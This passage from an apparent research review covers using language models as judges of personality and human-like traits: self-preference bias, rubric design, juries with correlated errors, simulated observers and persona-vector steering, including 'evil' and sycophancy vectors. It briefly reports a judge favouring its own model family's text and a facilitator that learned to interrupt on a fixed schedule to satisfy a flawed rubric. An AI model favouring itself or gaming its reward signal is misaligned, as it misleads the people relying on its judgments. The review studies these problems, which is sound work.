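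GPT-5 scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. A judge that was equally lenient to everyone would have the same gap for both families, so the possible family bias is the difference between the gaps, 0.18 points. The researchers report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = .07), but this is weak evidence that GPT-5 was unbiased. Their other statistics imply about 27 submissions per family. If the p-value comes from an ordinary t-test, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.02 to +0.37, which includes both zero and twice the estimated bias. If the true difference is 0.18, they would need roughly 60 submissions per family for an 80% chance of detecting it.

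GPT-5's scores also agreed more closely with human scores on Claude submissions (a rank correlation of .48) than on GPT submissions (.18). Morabito and colleagues advise readers to treat the Claude results as more reliable. But with 27 submissions in each group, a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

The design would probably underestimate a preference for GPT-5's own writing, because only about a third of the GPT participants used GPT-5, people shaped the results themselves, and the same image generator drew every picture. A larger gap for GPT submissions would not have proved that judges favour their own model family either, since other companies' judges might overrate the same submissions. Adding a Claude judge would separate these explanations, as comparing judges did for Qwen and Yi.

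### Consequences for trait ratings

In all of these studies, judges decided which text was better or whether it met a standard, whereas a trait rating describes what a text is like. A judge that favours its own writing may well rate it as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic, but has no obvious reason to rate it as more extraverted. Self-preference should therefore matter most for traits that people consider desirable or undesirable. This is an inference, since there seems to be no published test of self-preference in personality ratings.

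The closest evidence comes from Pombal and colleagues' analysis of medical conversations. Judges favoured their own replies more on communication, where warmth and tone would count, than on accuracy. GPT-4's favourable ratings of the stories it wrote for Jiang and colleagues also fit the prediction, but it rated only its own stories and might have rated other authors' stories just as favourably.

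A model judge that recovers assigned traits well could still favour its own text. In Wigler and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 scored another GPT model's stories no more accurately than a Claude model did. But the study measured accuracy by correlation, which would not change if GPT-5.4 scored every GPT story too generously by the same amount.

Self-preference should be limited in trait ratings because judges usually rate one text at a time. GPT-4 was much worse at recognising its own summaries when it had nothing to compare them with, and Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two texts than when they scored one. Ratings of single conversations are therefore probably less affected than the pairwise comparisons that some developers use to train a chatbot's character.

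Familiarity could still distort experiments that change a model's personality. A constant bonus for familiar text would cancel out when scores from before and after the change are compared, but the change may also make the text less predictable to the judge. If the judge gives the text lower scores for agreeableness for that reason, the model will seem to have become less kind even if it hasn't.

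Extending Contreras's data would test these predictions with little extra work. He deliberately left out each judge's ratings of its own company's models. Someone could collect those ratings and compare them with the other two judges' scores for the same replies. The 300 replies that people rated would show which judges were closer to human readers. The test would need separate results for each trait, because a judge might inflate its own company's scores for responsiveness, which sounds like praise, without inflating them for verbosity, which does not.

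## Writing the rubric: scoring human-like behaviour in chatbot conversations

Researchers usually can't change how a model judge was trained, but they do write its rubric, and the wording affects many of the errors described so far. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) has one of the best-documented rubrics, used to measure how human-like chatbots seem in conversation. "Human-like" is as broad an impression as "agreeable", so the same method could also work for personality traits.

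### Fourteen behaviours in place of one impression

Ibrahim and colleagues divided the impression of human-likeness into 14 behaviours that earlier research had linked to people treating chatbots as human. They adapted a short definition of each from dictionaries.

| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns |
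| Claims to have internal states | Desires, emotions, agency |
| Claims to have a body | Physical embodiment, physical movement, sensory input |
| Building a relationship with the user | Empathy, validation, relatability, explicit reference to a friendship or romance |

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 conversations with each of four chatbots, on subjects such as planning a trip or recovering from burnout. Each conversation had five chatbot replies. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a single-question test would have missed much of this behaviour.

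A simple program counted the first-person pronouns. Model judges looked for the other 13 behaviours.

### The judge's instructions and the vote

Each request to a judge contained one message from the user, the chatbot's reply and the definition of one behaviour. For the relationship-building behaviours, the judge decided whether the reply showed the behaviour towards the user. For the others, it decided whether the chatbot claimed to have the quality itself, because a chatbot can talk about the user's childhood without claiming to have had one.

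The researchers added examples of replies that did not show the behaviour and told the judge to take statements at face value. The judge then wrote a short explanation followed by "Yes" or "No". Its input did not include the earlier turns, so it could not detect anything that depends on the whole conversation, such as a chatbot growing warmer over time.

Three judges (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo) answered each question three times. The researchers took each judge's most common answer and counted a behaviour as present if at least two judges said yes. This gives each judge equal weight and stops one very consistent judge from deciding the result. A behaviour can therefore count as present with only four yes answers out of nine (two, two and none from the three judges) but absent with five (three, one and one).

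The procedure takes 117 requests per reply, or 561,600 for each chatbot.

### How well people and judges agreed

A judge's three answers to the same question were nearly always identical. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest asking only once in future, which would cut the cost by two thirds. Much of the consistency between answers arose because most of the behaviours were rare, so the judge usually answered no all three times.

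Pairs of judges also agreed at similar rates, so none was regularly outvoted. They differed most clearly on empathy and validation, where GPT-4 Turbo and Claude agreed least.

For the human comparison, 37 professional raters labelled 924 exchanges, three to each exchange. The table shows six of the 13 behaviours. Precision is the share of the judges' answers that matched the human majority, calculated separately for "yes" and "no" and then averaged, weighted by how common each answer was.

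| Behaviour | Agreement between two people | Krippendorff's alpha among people | Precision of the judges' combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87% | .62 | .91 |
| Physical movement | 84% | .55 | .92 |
| Emotions | 71% | .31 | .80 |
| Validation | 70% | .27 | .81 |
| Empathy | 56% | .11 | .64 |
| Explicit reference to a relationship | 96% | .10 | 1.00 |

Except for GPT-4 Turbo on validation, the model judges agreed with an individual person about as often as two people agreed with each other, and sometimes more often. Agreement between people is a fair baseline, but a low one for behaviours on which people hardly agreed.

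The researchers point out that alpha tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the other. That explains the low alpha in the relationship row. The published figures imply that people answered yes only about 2.5% of the time, and that when one person did, another agreed about one time in eight. A judge that always answered no would have had a precision of at least .98, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the judges can recognise such a reference.

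It does not explain the low agreement on empathy. By the same calculation, people answered yes about half the time, but they still agreed barely more often than chance. Empathy was defined as "demonstrating an understanding" of the user's emotional state, which readers still have to interpret. Personal history was easier to judge because a chatbot either mentions a childhood or doesn't.

The human raters and the model judges also had slightly different instructions. The human raters learned that "I love going on walks with my dad" implies that the writer can walk, while the model judges had to avoid inferences beyond what the text explicitly stated. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

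### Whether the behaviours make a chatbot seem human

Agreement on each behaviour would not show that the 14 together measure what users mean by "human-like". To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. Roughly half talked to a version instructed to show the behaviours, and the rest to a version instructed to avoid them. The judges' counts differed clearly between the two versions. Participants also rated the first version as more human-like, at 4.00 compared with 3.25 on a five-point survey. When describing the chatbot in their own words, users of the first version were more likely to write about it as they would about a person.

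This is stronger evidence than most personality rubrics have, because it links the judges' counts to the impressions of people who used the chatbot. But the two versions differed in all the behaviours at once, and one claimed to be sentient and to have a body. So the experiment cannot show which behaviours mattered, or whether the smaller differences between ordinary chatbots would affect users.

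### Scoring users on ten traits

A numerical scale produced weaker agreement in *Principal Trait Analysis* (Ikram, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people work with AI. A language model read conversations between students and an AI tutor and wrote up to five observations about each student's behaviour. A program grouped similar observations, and the language model named each group as a candidate trait. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then scored every conversation on every candidate trait from 1 ("not at all reflected") to 5 ("reflected to the greatest extent"). The researchers kept ten traits that varied a lot between students and overlapped little.

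The ten traits explained additional differences in exam results among students in one semester but not clearly in the next. Two experienced tutors checked the scores by rating ten conversations on all ten traits, using the judge's scale.

| Comparison | Same score | Within one point | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor and tutor | 43% | 70% | .45 | .62 |
| Judge and first tutor | 26% | 60% | .23 | .35 |
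| Judge and second tutor | 33% | 75% | .34 | .60 |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and a rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. The judge agreed moderately with the tutors on the order of the scores, though much more closely with one tutor than with the other. It was worse at matching exact scores, partly because it scored 0.56 points higher than one tutor and 0.76 higher than the other.

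Results varied widely between traits. The tutors agreed well on how much a student sought clarification of concepts (weighted kappa .71), and their scores were half a point apart on average. The judge's scores were more than a point away from both tutors', so human disagreement does not explain that error. On how specific the student's task details were, the tutors agreed no better than chance (−.02) and were 1.7 points apart, while the judge was only about one point from each. A judge whose scores fall between those of two people who disagree will look accurate even if it cannot identify the trait.

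With ten conversations, the figures for single traits are very uncertain. Qwen3-4B is small, and a larger model might do better. The tutors saw only the students' messages, but the judge's instructions mention the AI tutor's replies as context, so the tutors and the judge may not have had the same evidence.

### Broad trait or observable behaviour

A broad question leaves the judge to decide which features count and how much. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 judges and found that they largely agreed about specific qualities of a reply, but could disagree about which reply was better because they weighted those qualities differently. If the same happens with traits, two judges could agree that a reply is polite but blunt and still give it different scores for agreeableness.

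Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of narrower questions for personality in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*. They took replies written to fit a profile such as "high agreeableness" and made mismatches by changing the profile or substituting a reply written for another trait. A judge had to score the true match higher than both mismatches. Some judges rated the overall fit from 1 to 5. Others used the researchers' method, PRISM, which covers a reply's purpose, its attitude to the other person, and its style. For each of these, the judge chooses between a description that fits the profile, one that contradicts it, and one for replies that are mixed or show too little to tell. PRISM averages the probabilities that the judge assigns to the fitting descriptions.

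On the hardest set, Qwen2.5 put the true match first in 36.5% of cases with the overall score and 68.2% with PRISM. Most of that gain comes from avoiding ties, which counted as failures and which whole-number scores often produce. When ties earned half a point, PRISM still beat the overall score by 9 to 18 percentage points across three open models. But PRISM changed both the questions and the way the score is calculated, so the improvement can't be attributed to the narrower questions alone.

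The narrower questions did not make people agree more, with three annotators reaching alphas of .57 to .69 for overall fit and .56 to .66 for the separate aspects. Attitude and style are still impressions, though, and the results for personal history and empathy suggest that what matters is whether a reader can point to the words that justify an answer. Contreras's ratings of 25 models also favoured concrete traits. None of these studies scored the same texts with both a broad trait question and a list of observable behaviours and then compared the two with human readers, so the evidence for scoring observable behaviours is good but indirect.

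### Yes or no, or a numerical scale

A yes-or-no question records less about a single reply than a rating scale does, but the share of replies that get a yes is a fine-grained score. If 50 of 100 replies show a behaviour, the standard error of that share is 5 percentage points. Researchers can also check a yes against the text more easily than they can check a rating of 4.

The share of replies that show a behaviour doesn't measure how strong the behaviour is. A chatbot that is slightly encouraging in every reply and one that gushes in every reply would both score 100%. Binary questions also don't remove leniency, because a lenient judge says yes too often. The small models that sorted people into high and low on the Big Five often gave everyone the same answer.

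No study seems to have directly compared the two formats on personality ratings. Li and colleagues found that changing an overall scale from five points to seven noticeably altered how well judges separated matches from mismatches, so the format matters, but their result doesn't show which format is best. Later sections cover scales from 0 to 100 and choosing between two texts.

### Anchors and examples

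Anchors describe what particular scores mean. With the tutoring scale's labels, such as "moderately reflected", each rater must decide how much is moderate. *PersonalPlan* (2026), a study of AI tutoring for programmers, instead describes concrete behaviour at scores of 1, 3 and 5, and the researchers checked the descriptions against human ratings in a pilot (kappa of at least .65). That is good practice, but they did not compare the anchors with vaguer ones.

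Scored examples have better support, because they reduced central tendency in the clock-drawing audit. In pilot tests, Ibrahim and colleagues found that examples of both the presence and absence of a behaviour led judges to report behaviours that were not there, and that examples of absence alone improved precision. They give no figures, and a judge that reports fewer behaviours may also miss more real cases.

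Giving a model scored examples does not guarantee that it will rate as people do. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about university policy, and gave GPT-5.4 the human raters' scale and three scored examples to judge the answers. GPT-5.4 still rated their correctness 0.2 points too high on a scale from 0 to 2, and its agreement with people was low (kappa = .14).

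### Opposite wording and missing evidence

Contreras's pairs of opposite statements counter a judge's tendency to agree. If a judge gives a 4 both to "the student explains the problem" and to "the student leaves the problem unexplained", reversing the second score to 2 and averaging gives 3. This cancels the bias, and researchers can also detect it by comparing the two scores. The method would suit the judge in the tutoring study, which scored too high on average. But none of the studies here compared judges with and without opposite wording, so the method's effect on accuracy is untested.

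A "no evidence" option is more important for scales that run from one extreme to the other, as Big Five scales usually do. A 1 for agreeableness means hostile, so without a separate option, a 3 covers both moderate and unclear cases, as it did for Nagao and colleagues. PRISM's middle option also combines mixed and missing evidence. When a scale instead measures how much of a behaviour is present, a reply without that behaviour can score 1.

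No study here tests whether a separate option improves ratings. It would, however, let researchers exclude or count those replies, which they can't do when the replies are mixed in with the 3s.

### One trait per request, and reasons before the score

Ibrahim and colleagues and Ikram and colleagues both asked about one trait or behaviour at a time. Neither group tested this choice, but Sunkavalli's essay audit did, and found that separate requests roughly halved the median halo. Asking separately is the best-supported choice in the list, although the evidence is from essays. The number of requests is manageable with a small model. Scoring all the traits in the tutoring study and a parallel study of programmers took about 581,000 requests and 10 hours on one graphics processor.

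A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so its explanation can influence the score only if it comes first. Ibrahim and colleagues' judges explained before scoring, while Ikram and colleagues' judge gave the score first. Tests of whether explaining first helps have had mixed results. In Li and colleagues' hardest test, having judges consider the three aspects before giving an overall score raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 44.6% to 46.6% but lowered Qwen2.5's from 36.5% to 28.4%. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to the ratings of the Kent State interviews.

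### Agreeableness as three questions

Suppose a user has missed a deadline after misreading the date, feels awful about it and wants to know how to tell their manager. Consider three possible replies:

- Reply A: "That's a horrible feeling, but you can put it right. Tell your manager today and suggest a new date."
- Reply B: "Tell your manager today and suggest a new date."
- Reply C: "You should have checked the date. Tell your manager today and suggest a new one."

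A judge could answer three questions about each reply, in separate requests, with "yes", "no" or "no opportunity".

| Question | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply acknowledge a feeling or difficulty that the user described? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the reply encourage, thank or praise the user? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the reply blame, mock or scold the user? (reversed) | No | No | Yes |
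| Share of answers that count as agreeable | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

If the user had only asked when the Roman Empire fell, the answer to the first question would be "no opportunity", and researchers would leave it out of the average. Reply B is different because the user described a difficulty and it was ignored.

The questions also have weaknesses. The first is close to the definition of empathy that people hardly agreed on, and its narrower wording may or may not help. Nearly every commercial chatbot would get a "no" on the third, so it would do little to distinguish them, but it could identify a model that an experiment had made hostile. None of the three covers modesty or trust, which psychologists also count as part of agreeableness.

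Giving each question equal weight is arbitrary too. It would be better to have people rate the overall agreeableness of a set of replies, find the weights that best predict their ratings, and check those weights on new replies. If the three questions predicted the ratings poorly, the rubric would need different questions, even if the judge answered the current ones well.

### When a system learns from the rubric

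A poor rubric does more damage when another system learns from the judge's verdicts. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes training an AI facilitator for group conversations on such verdicts. With the first rubric, the judge agreed with human annotators at a kappa of only .29, and the facilitator learned to interrupt after a fixed number of turns, which no annotator had endorsed. The researchers noticed from the disagreements that people considered the state of the conversation before judging the action, so they rewrote the rubric to follow the same two steps.

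A judge can also select training data. *Large-Language-Models-as-a-Judge in Theory-Agnostic Adaptive Metric-Alignment* (Tan, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called JAM (Judge for Adaptive Metric-Alignment), in which the judge stays the same and a separate, smaller classifier adapts. The classifier learns from the student essays, which have Big Five labels, and from forum posts whose writers reported their type on the Myers–Briggs, a popular test that sorts people into 16 types.

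GPT-4o reads each training text with its label and decides whether the label is possible, ambiguous or impossible. Possible examples have full weight in training, ambiguous ones a weight of 0.2 and impossible ones a weight of zero. The researchers tried both filtering all the texts before training and checking only the texts that were difficult for the classifier during training.

Filtering beforehand raised average accuracy on the essays from 64.3% without a judge to 66.7%, counting high and low scorers equally. Checking during training gave 63.8%, slightly below the result without a judge. On the forum posts, accuracy was 79.8% without a judge, 80.6% with filtering beforehand and 77.5% with checking during training. Tan and colleagues report that the gain on the essays was statistically significant, but they used a single random seed, so another run might give a different gain. Changing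 the weight of the ambiguous examples made little difference.

No human readers checked the labels the judge rejected. If an extravert writes a quiet essay, the label is correct but looks impossible, and removing such people teaches the classifier that extraverts always sound extraverted.

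## Combining judges: observer agents and juries

Even with a good rubric, a single judge makes random errors, so researchers often collect several ratings and average them. They may ask one model repeatedly, use different models, or give copies of one model different roles. Averaging helps more when the judges make different mistakes.

### Relatives, friends and coworkers as judges

In psychology, an informant report is a rating of someone's personality by a person who knows them well. Huang and Hadfi (2025) tried this method with language models in *Beyond Self-Reports*. They had GPT-4o play 100 subjects, each with a random name, age and gender, and a level from 1 to 6 on each Big Five trait. They expressed each trait level as three adjectives, such as timid, silent and unsociable for low extraversion.

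GPT-4o also played 15 observers for each subject: five relatives, five friends and five people from work. It generated a relationship for each pair, such as mentor and mentee, and five everyday scenarios. The observer opened each conversation, and the two agents talked until both indicated it was over. Observers had no assigned personality and never saw the subject's adjectives.

Each observer then answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire about the subject, with their five conversations in its prompt, and the researchers averaged the observers' scores. The subject answered the same questionnaire about itself, with its adjectives still in the prompt. Simulating and rating one subject cost about $2.90.

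### Agreement with people and with the assigned profile

The table shows rank correlations.

| Trait | Assigned level and self-report | Assigned level and observers | People and self-report | People and observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .95 | .85 | .47 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 |
| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 |
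| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 |

The self-reports matched the assigned levels almost perfectly, probably because the subjects were restating their adjectives. They matched people's impressions less well. The observers agreed with people more closely than the self-reports did on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and about as closely on extraversion and conscientiousness.

The human evidence is limited because Huang and Hadfi collected only 16 valid responses. Each participant read five conversations between one subject and one observer, then filled in the questionnaire about the subject. With 16 cases, the 95% confidence interval around the observers' correlation of .48 for openness runs from about −.02 to .79.

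The observers' scores were also closer to people's on average. Across the five traits, they differed by 0.61 points on a scale from 1 to 5, while the self-reports differed by 1.18. The observers were still closer than the self-reports on every trait when Qwen2.5 or Llama-3 replaced GPT-4o. Some of this advantage may come from cautious scoring, as with ChatGPT's scores for the Czech letters.

### Why the subjects rated themselves as less agreeable

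The observers rated the subjects 0.91 points higher on agreeableness than the subjects rated themselves, a gap of more than one standard deviation. The gap for conscientiousness was 0.39 points, or about half a standard deviation. Gaps for the other traits were 0.20 points or less and not statistically significant. In a review that Huang and Hadfi cite, the average gap between people's ratings of themselves and ratings by someone close to them was at most 0.27 standard deviations on any trait.

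The agreeableness gap also appeared with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, and it remained when Huang and Hadfi reworded the prompts, reversed the order of the answer options or presented all 50 items at once. They treat it as a bias in the models' self-reports and suspect that it comes from training models to act as users prefer.

The training may have affected the conversations instead. One subject, Ethan, was assigned the lowest possible level of agreeableness. When his mentor Jacob asked for advice about dividing a project's resources, Ethan was unadventurous and unsure of himself, but he apologised for not being more help and agreed with Jacob's suggestion. He rated his own agreeableness at 1.7, Jacob rated it at 2.8, and the 15 observers averaged 3.0. Ethan's self-rating matches the instruction, but GPT-4o had failed to play a disagreeable man in the conversation, and the observers' ratings reflect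 that. The models' default character showed through in the invented life stories in much the same way.

Observer leniency is unlikely to explain most of the gap, though it would produce one in the same direction. People's agreeableness ratings differed from the observers' by 0.47 points on average, and from the self-reports by 1.19.

### Five to seven observers

To see how many observers were needed, Huang and Hadfi drew random groups of 1 to 15 observers and correlated each group's average rating with the assigned levels and the self-reports. For most traits, the correlations rose up to about five observers and then levelled off near .85, though for neuroticism this took about seven. The correlation between openness ratings and the assigned levels stayed at about .60 however many observers they added. They conclude that five to seven observers are enough.

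This number applies to recovering the assigned profile. The researchers didn't report how agreement with people changed as they added observers. Each new observer also brought five new conversations, so the improvement may come from more text as much as from more judges. One observer reading 25 conversations might do as well as five observers reading five each.

The early levelling off does not mean that the average had become accurate. If a subject never shows its assigned openness, every observer will miss it, and adding more will not help.

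### Averaging when judges share errors

Averaging over several judges reduces chance error just as averaging over many replies did for the 25 models. Suppose that trait expression accounts for 30% of the variance in one judge's scores and error for the other 70%, so that the judge's reliability is .30. Averaging five judges cuts the variance of independent errors to a fifth, and the trait's share rises to .30 ÷ (.30 + .14), or .68. For k judges, each with reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula in this form is:

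reliability of the average = r ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ k)

Each extra judge adds less than the one before. Seven judges reach .75 and fifteen reach .87.

The formula assumes that one judge's error on a text gives no hint of another's. Model judges break this assumption if, say, they all mistake polish for conscientiousness. Let c be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. As a share of one judge's error variance, the error left after averaging is:

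remaining error = c + (1 − c) ÷ k

Averaging judges' scores reduces only the error that the judges do not share. If their errors correlate at .5, averaging five judges leaves .6 of a single judge's error variance, and adding more judges cannot bring it below .5.

The table applies both formulas to judges with a reliability of .30. Its last column shows the reliability researchers would estimate from how well the judges agree with one another.

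| Number of judges | Reliability if errors are independent | Reliability if errors correlate at .5 | Reliability estimated from the judges' agreement, errors correlated at .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .30 | .65 |
| 5 | .68 | .42 | .90 |
| 7 | .75 | .43 | .93 |
| 15 | .87 | .45 | .97 |

The estimates in the last column are far too high because shared errors make judges agree, and a researcher can't tell from agreement alone whether it comes from a shared error or from the trait. A researcher could report a reliability of .90 for five judges when the true figure was .42. The responsiveness ratings in Contreras's study, which followed the models' self-descriptions more closely than people's ratings did, may contain a bias that all the judges shared.

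### How correlated the errors are

Yang, Hou and Yang's audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), measured error correlation in judges that had to pick the better of two responses. The researchers built each jury by asking one model the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and taking the majority vote.

On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, errors correlated at .94 to .97 within juries of Qwen3 models and at .66 to .71 within juries of MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. It is a poor example of what juries can do because it scored below chance, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

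Predictions of the juries' results that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second dataset. Including the measured correlation reduced the typical error to 0.8 and 0.4 points. Under the same model, a judge that is right 70% of the time and has an error correlation of .7 would reach only about 71% with five votes, compared with 84% if the votes were independent.

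Juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict, and two other studies found the same. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had each labelled. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of responses with a known better answer. Both convert the correlation into an effective number of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would contain as much error:

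effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

However many judges there are, this cannot exceed 1 ÷ c.

| Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model asked five times (Yang and colleagues) | .94 to .97 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| One MiniMax model asked five times (Yang and colleagues) | .66 to .71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | .39 | 2.2 |
| Five open models with two prompt formats each (Hossain and colleagues) | .21 | 3.5 |
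| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | .56 | 1.4 |

Human labels are not fully independent either, since some items confuse everyone. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models.

Choosing judges from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, as do more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (.42) as between three Gemini models (.40), and the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all paired models from different companies. In the fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen judge's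 errors were more similar to a Gemma judge's than to a smaller Qwen judge's.

None of these studies measured error correlation in trait ratings, and their tasks had a reference answer for each item. For traits, the closest evidence is that two scorers of the invented life stories made almost the same pattern of errors. Measuring the correlation directly would require many human ratings per text, because with only a few, chance error in the human average would look like an error the judges shared.

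### What a jury gains over one judge

On the sentence task, Kohli's panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed on the sentence task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) covers ratings on ordered scales, which are closer to trait ratings. Taking the median score of several judges was not clearly better than using the best judge on any of its seven datasets.

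Comparing a group of judges with the best single judge is a demanding test, because researchers need human ratings to know which judge is best. In *PersonaArena* (2026), a test of how well models play characters, scores from several judges that debated correlated at .68 with human ratings, compared with .67 for Qwen3-32B alone and .33 for DeepSeek-R1 alone. The group did barely better than Qwen3-32B, but using it avoided the risk of picking the worse judge. Averaging seven models also gave the best agreement with self-report for Wright and colleagues' recordings.

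A jury's accuracy depends on how accurate its members are as well as how independent their errors are. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models correlated at only .07 with those of small open models. Combining six leading models with five small open ones raised the effective number of judges to 3.8. Yet this mixed jury was right in 91.5% of cases, slightly less than the 93.3% for a jury of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three models made fewer mistakes, although they shared more of them.

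Extra judges can also make a result look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of texts, there are 1,000 votes but still only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs from one category of questions. A test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

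### One model in several roles

Huang and Hadfi's coworker observers gave higher conscientiousness scores than friends and relatives did, and relatives gave higher agreeableness scores than coworkers did. The roles may have given GPT-4o different points of view. But each role also came with its own scenarios, and a subject may have behaved more dutifully at work and more warmly at home. The scores could therefore differ because the behavior in the text did, even if GPT-4o's point of view stayed the same.

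Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, gave 32 agents different occupations, levels of expertise and Big Five profiles, and had each agent talk to a chatbot about 15 tasks and score its performance. The reliability of the scores, meaning agreement about which tasks the chatbot handled better, was .29 for one agent and .93 for all 32. In a control with 32 identical agents that had no persona, it was .30 and .93. The personas did not improve reliability, and the increase came from averaging over many separate conversations.

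The roles did change the conversations. Agents playing experts asked harder questions and gave lower scores. Another model, which scored the transcripts without knowing who had taken part, also rated the experts' conversations slightly lower (.909, against .934 for novices). Jung and Na warn that biases of the underlying model, such as favoring long replies, do not show up in these reliability figures because they cause no disagreement between the agents.

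Other results suggest that assigning a model a role in the prompt does little to make it a different rater. *SLMJury* (2026) tested six judge personas, including a lenient and a strict one, on checking whether answers were correct. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, one of the strongest judges, varied by only 0.08% between them. The lenient persona reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 10%, because it lowered the model's threshold for accepting an answer and so let through wrong answers that sounded plausible.

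A model needs more than a label to imitate a particular person. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a model that predicts a rater's judgments from examples of their earlier ones. With a single example, it did no better on harmlessness than with an example from another rater, but with eight, its accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 46.0% when the examples came from someone else. Huang and Hadfi's observers were given a relationship but no record of how such a person rates others.

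The argument for persona panels is that readers differ. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) says that asking one judge repeatedly reduces random variation but does not represent a wider range of users. It therefore proposes giving each persona a history of past statements instead of only a list of adjectives. Such personas may still make correlated errors. Kohli lists persona prompts among the changes that might alter the correlation, but his study did not test them.

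Until someone shows otherwise, it is safer to treat Huang and Hadfi's 15 observers as one rater who has read 15 sets of conversations. Having 15 sets is still useful because varied situations give a subject more chances to show its traits. A direct test would have GPT-4o rate the same conversations in the roles of relatives, friends and coworkers, and again with no role, and have a larger group of people rate them too. If the roles supply separate points of view, their average should match the people's ratings better than the average of the same number of GPT-4o ratings made without a role.

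## Model judges as the outcome measure in steering experiments

Steering changes how a language model writes without rewording its instructions or training it further. While the model generates text, researchers add a vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. A vector that stands for a trait is called a persona vector, and adding it should make the text show more of that trait. Researchers usually measure the effect with a model judge. Some studies of character training use steering as a baseline.

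Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used the method to find out when traits form inside a model. They used OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The four traits they studied were evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour.

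### Building and testing a persona vector

The first step is to write pairs of contrasting prompts. For evil, one prompt describes a man called Alex whose every action aims to make others suffer, and the other describes him as having a strong conscience. Both then begin the same situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and the model continues the text. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations give 100 combinations for each trait.

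A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then gives each continuation two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence. The researchers keep only the continuations that show the intended character and are readable, with a threshold of 50 on each score. They record the model's activations at one layer for the texts they kept, average them separately for the two kinds of prompt, and subtract:

persona vector = mean activations for trait texts − mean activations for opposite texts

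Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for the evil texts and (1, 1) for the harmless ones. The vector would be the difference, (3, 0), so steering would raise the first number and leave the second unchanged. Real layers have thousands of numbers, and for the evil trait the researchers scaled the vector to half the typical size of the activations.

To test the vector, they steer the model while it continues 20 new, neutral situations, ten times each. The same judge scores the results:

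steering effect = average trait score with steering − average trait score without it

Moskvoretskii and colleagues built working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished chatbot. On the last pretraining checkpoint, the standard evil vector raised the average evil score by 11.2 points from a baseline of 1.5.

### Where a score of 90.1 comes from

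The judge is told to answer with a single number, but the published scores have decimals. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes a method that probably explains this. A program reads the judge's 20 most probable answers and averages the numbers among them, weighted by probability. If the judge gives 80 a probability of .40, 85 a probability of .35 and 90 a probability of .25, the score is 84.25. When numbers account for less than a quarter of the probability, the researchers treat the score as missing.

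Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, produces fewer ties than whole numbers on a five-point scale. But the extra decimals reflect how the judge divides its probability between answers, and they do not show that a reader would notice a difference between a 60 and a 70.

### One judge in two roles

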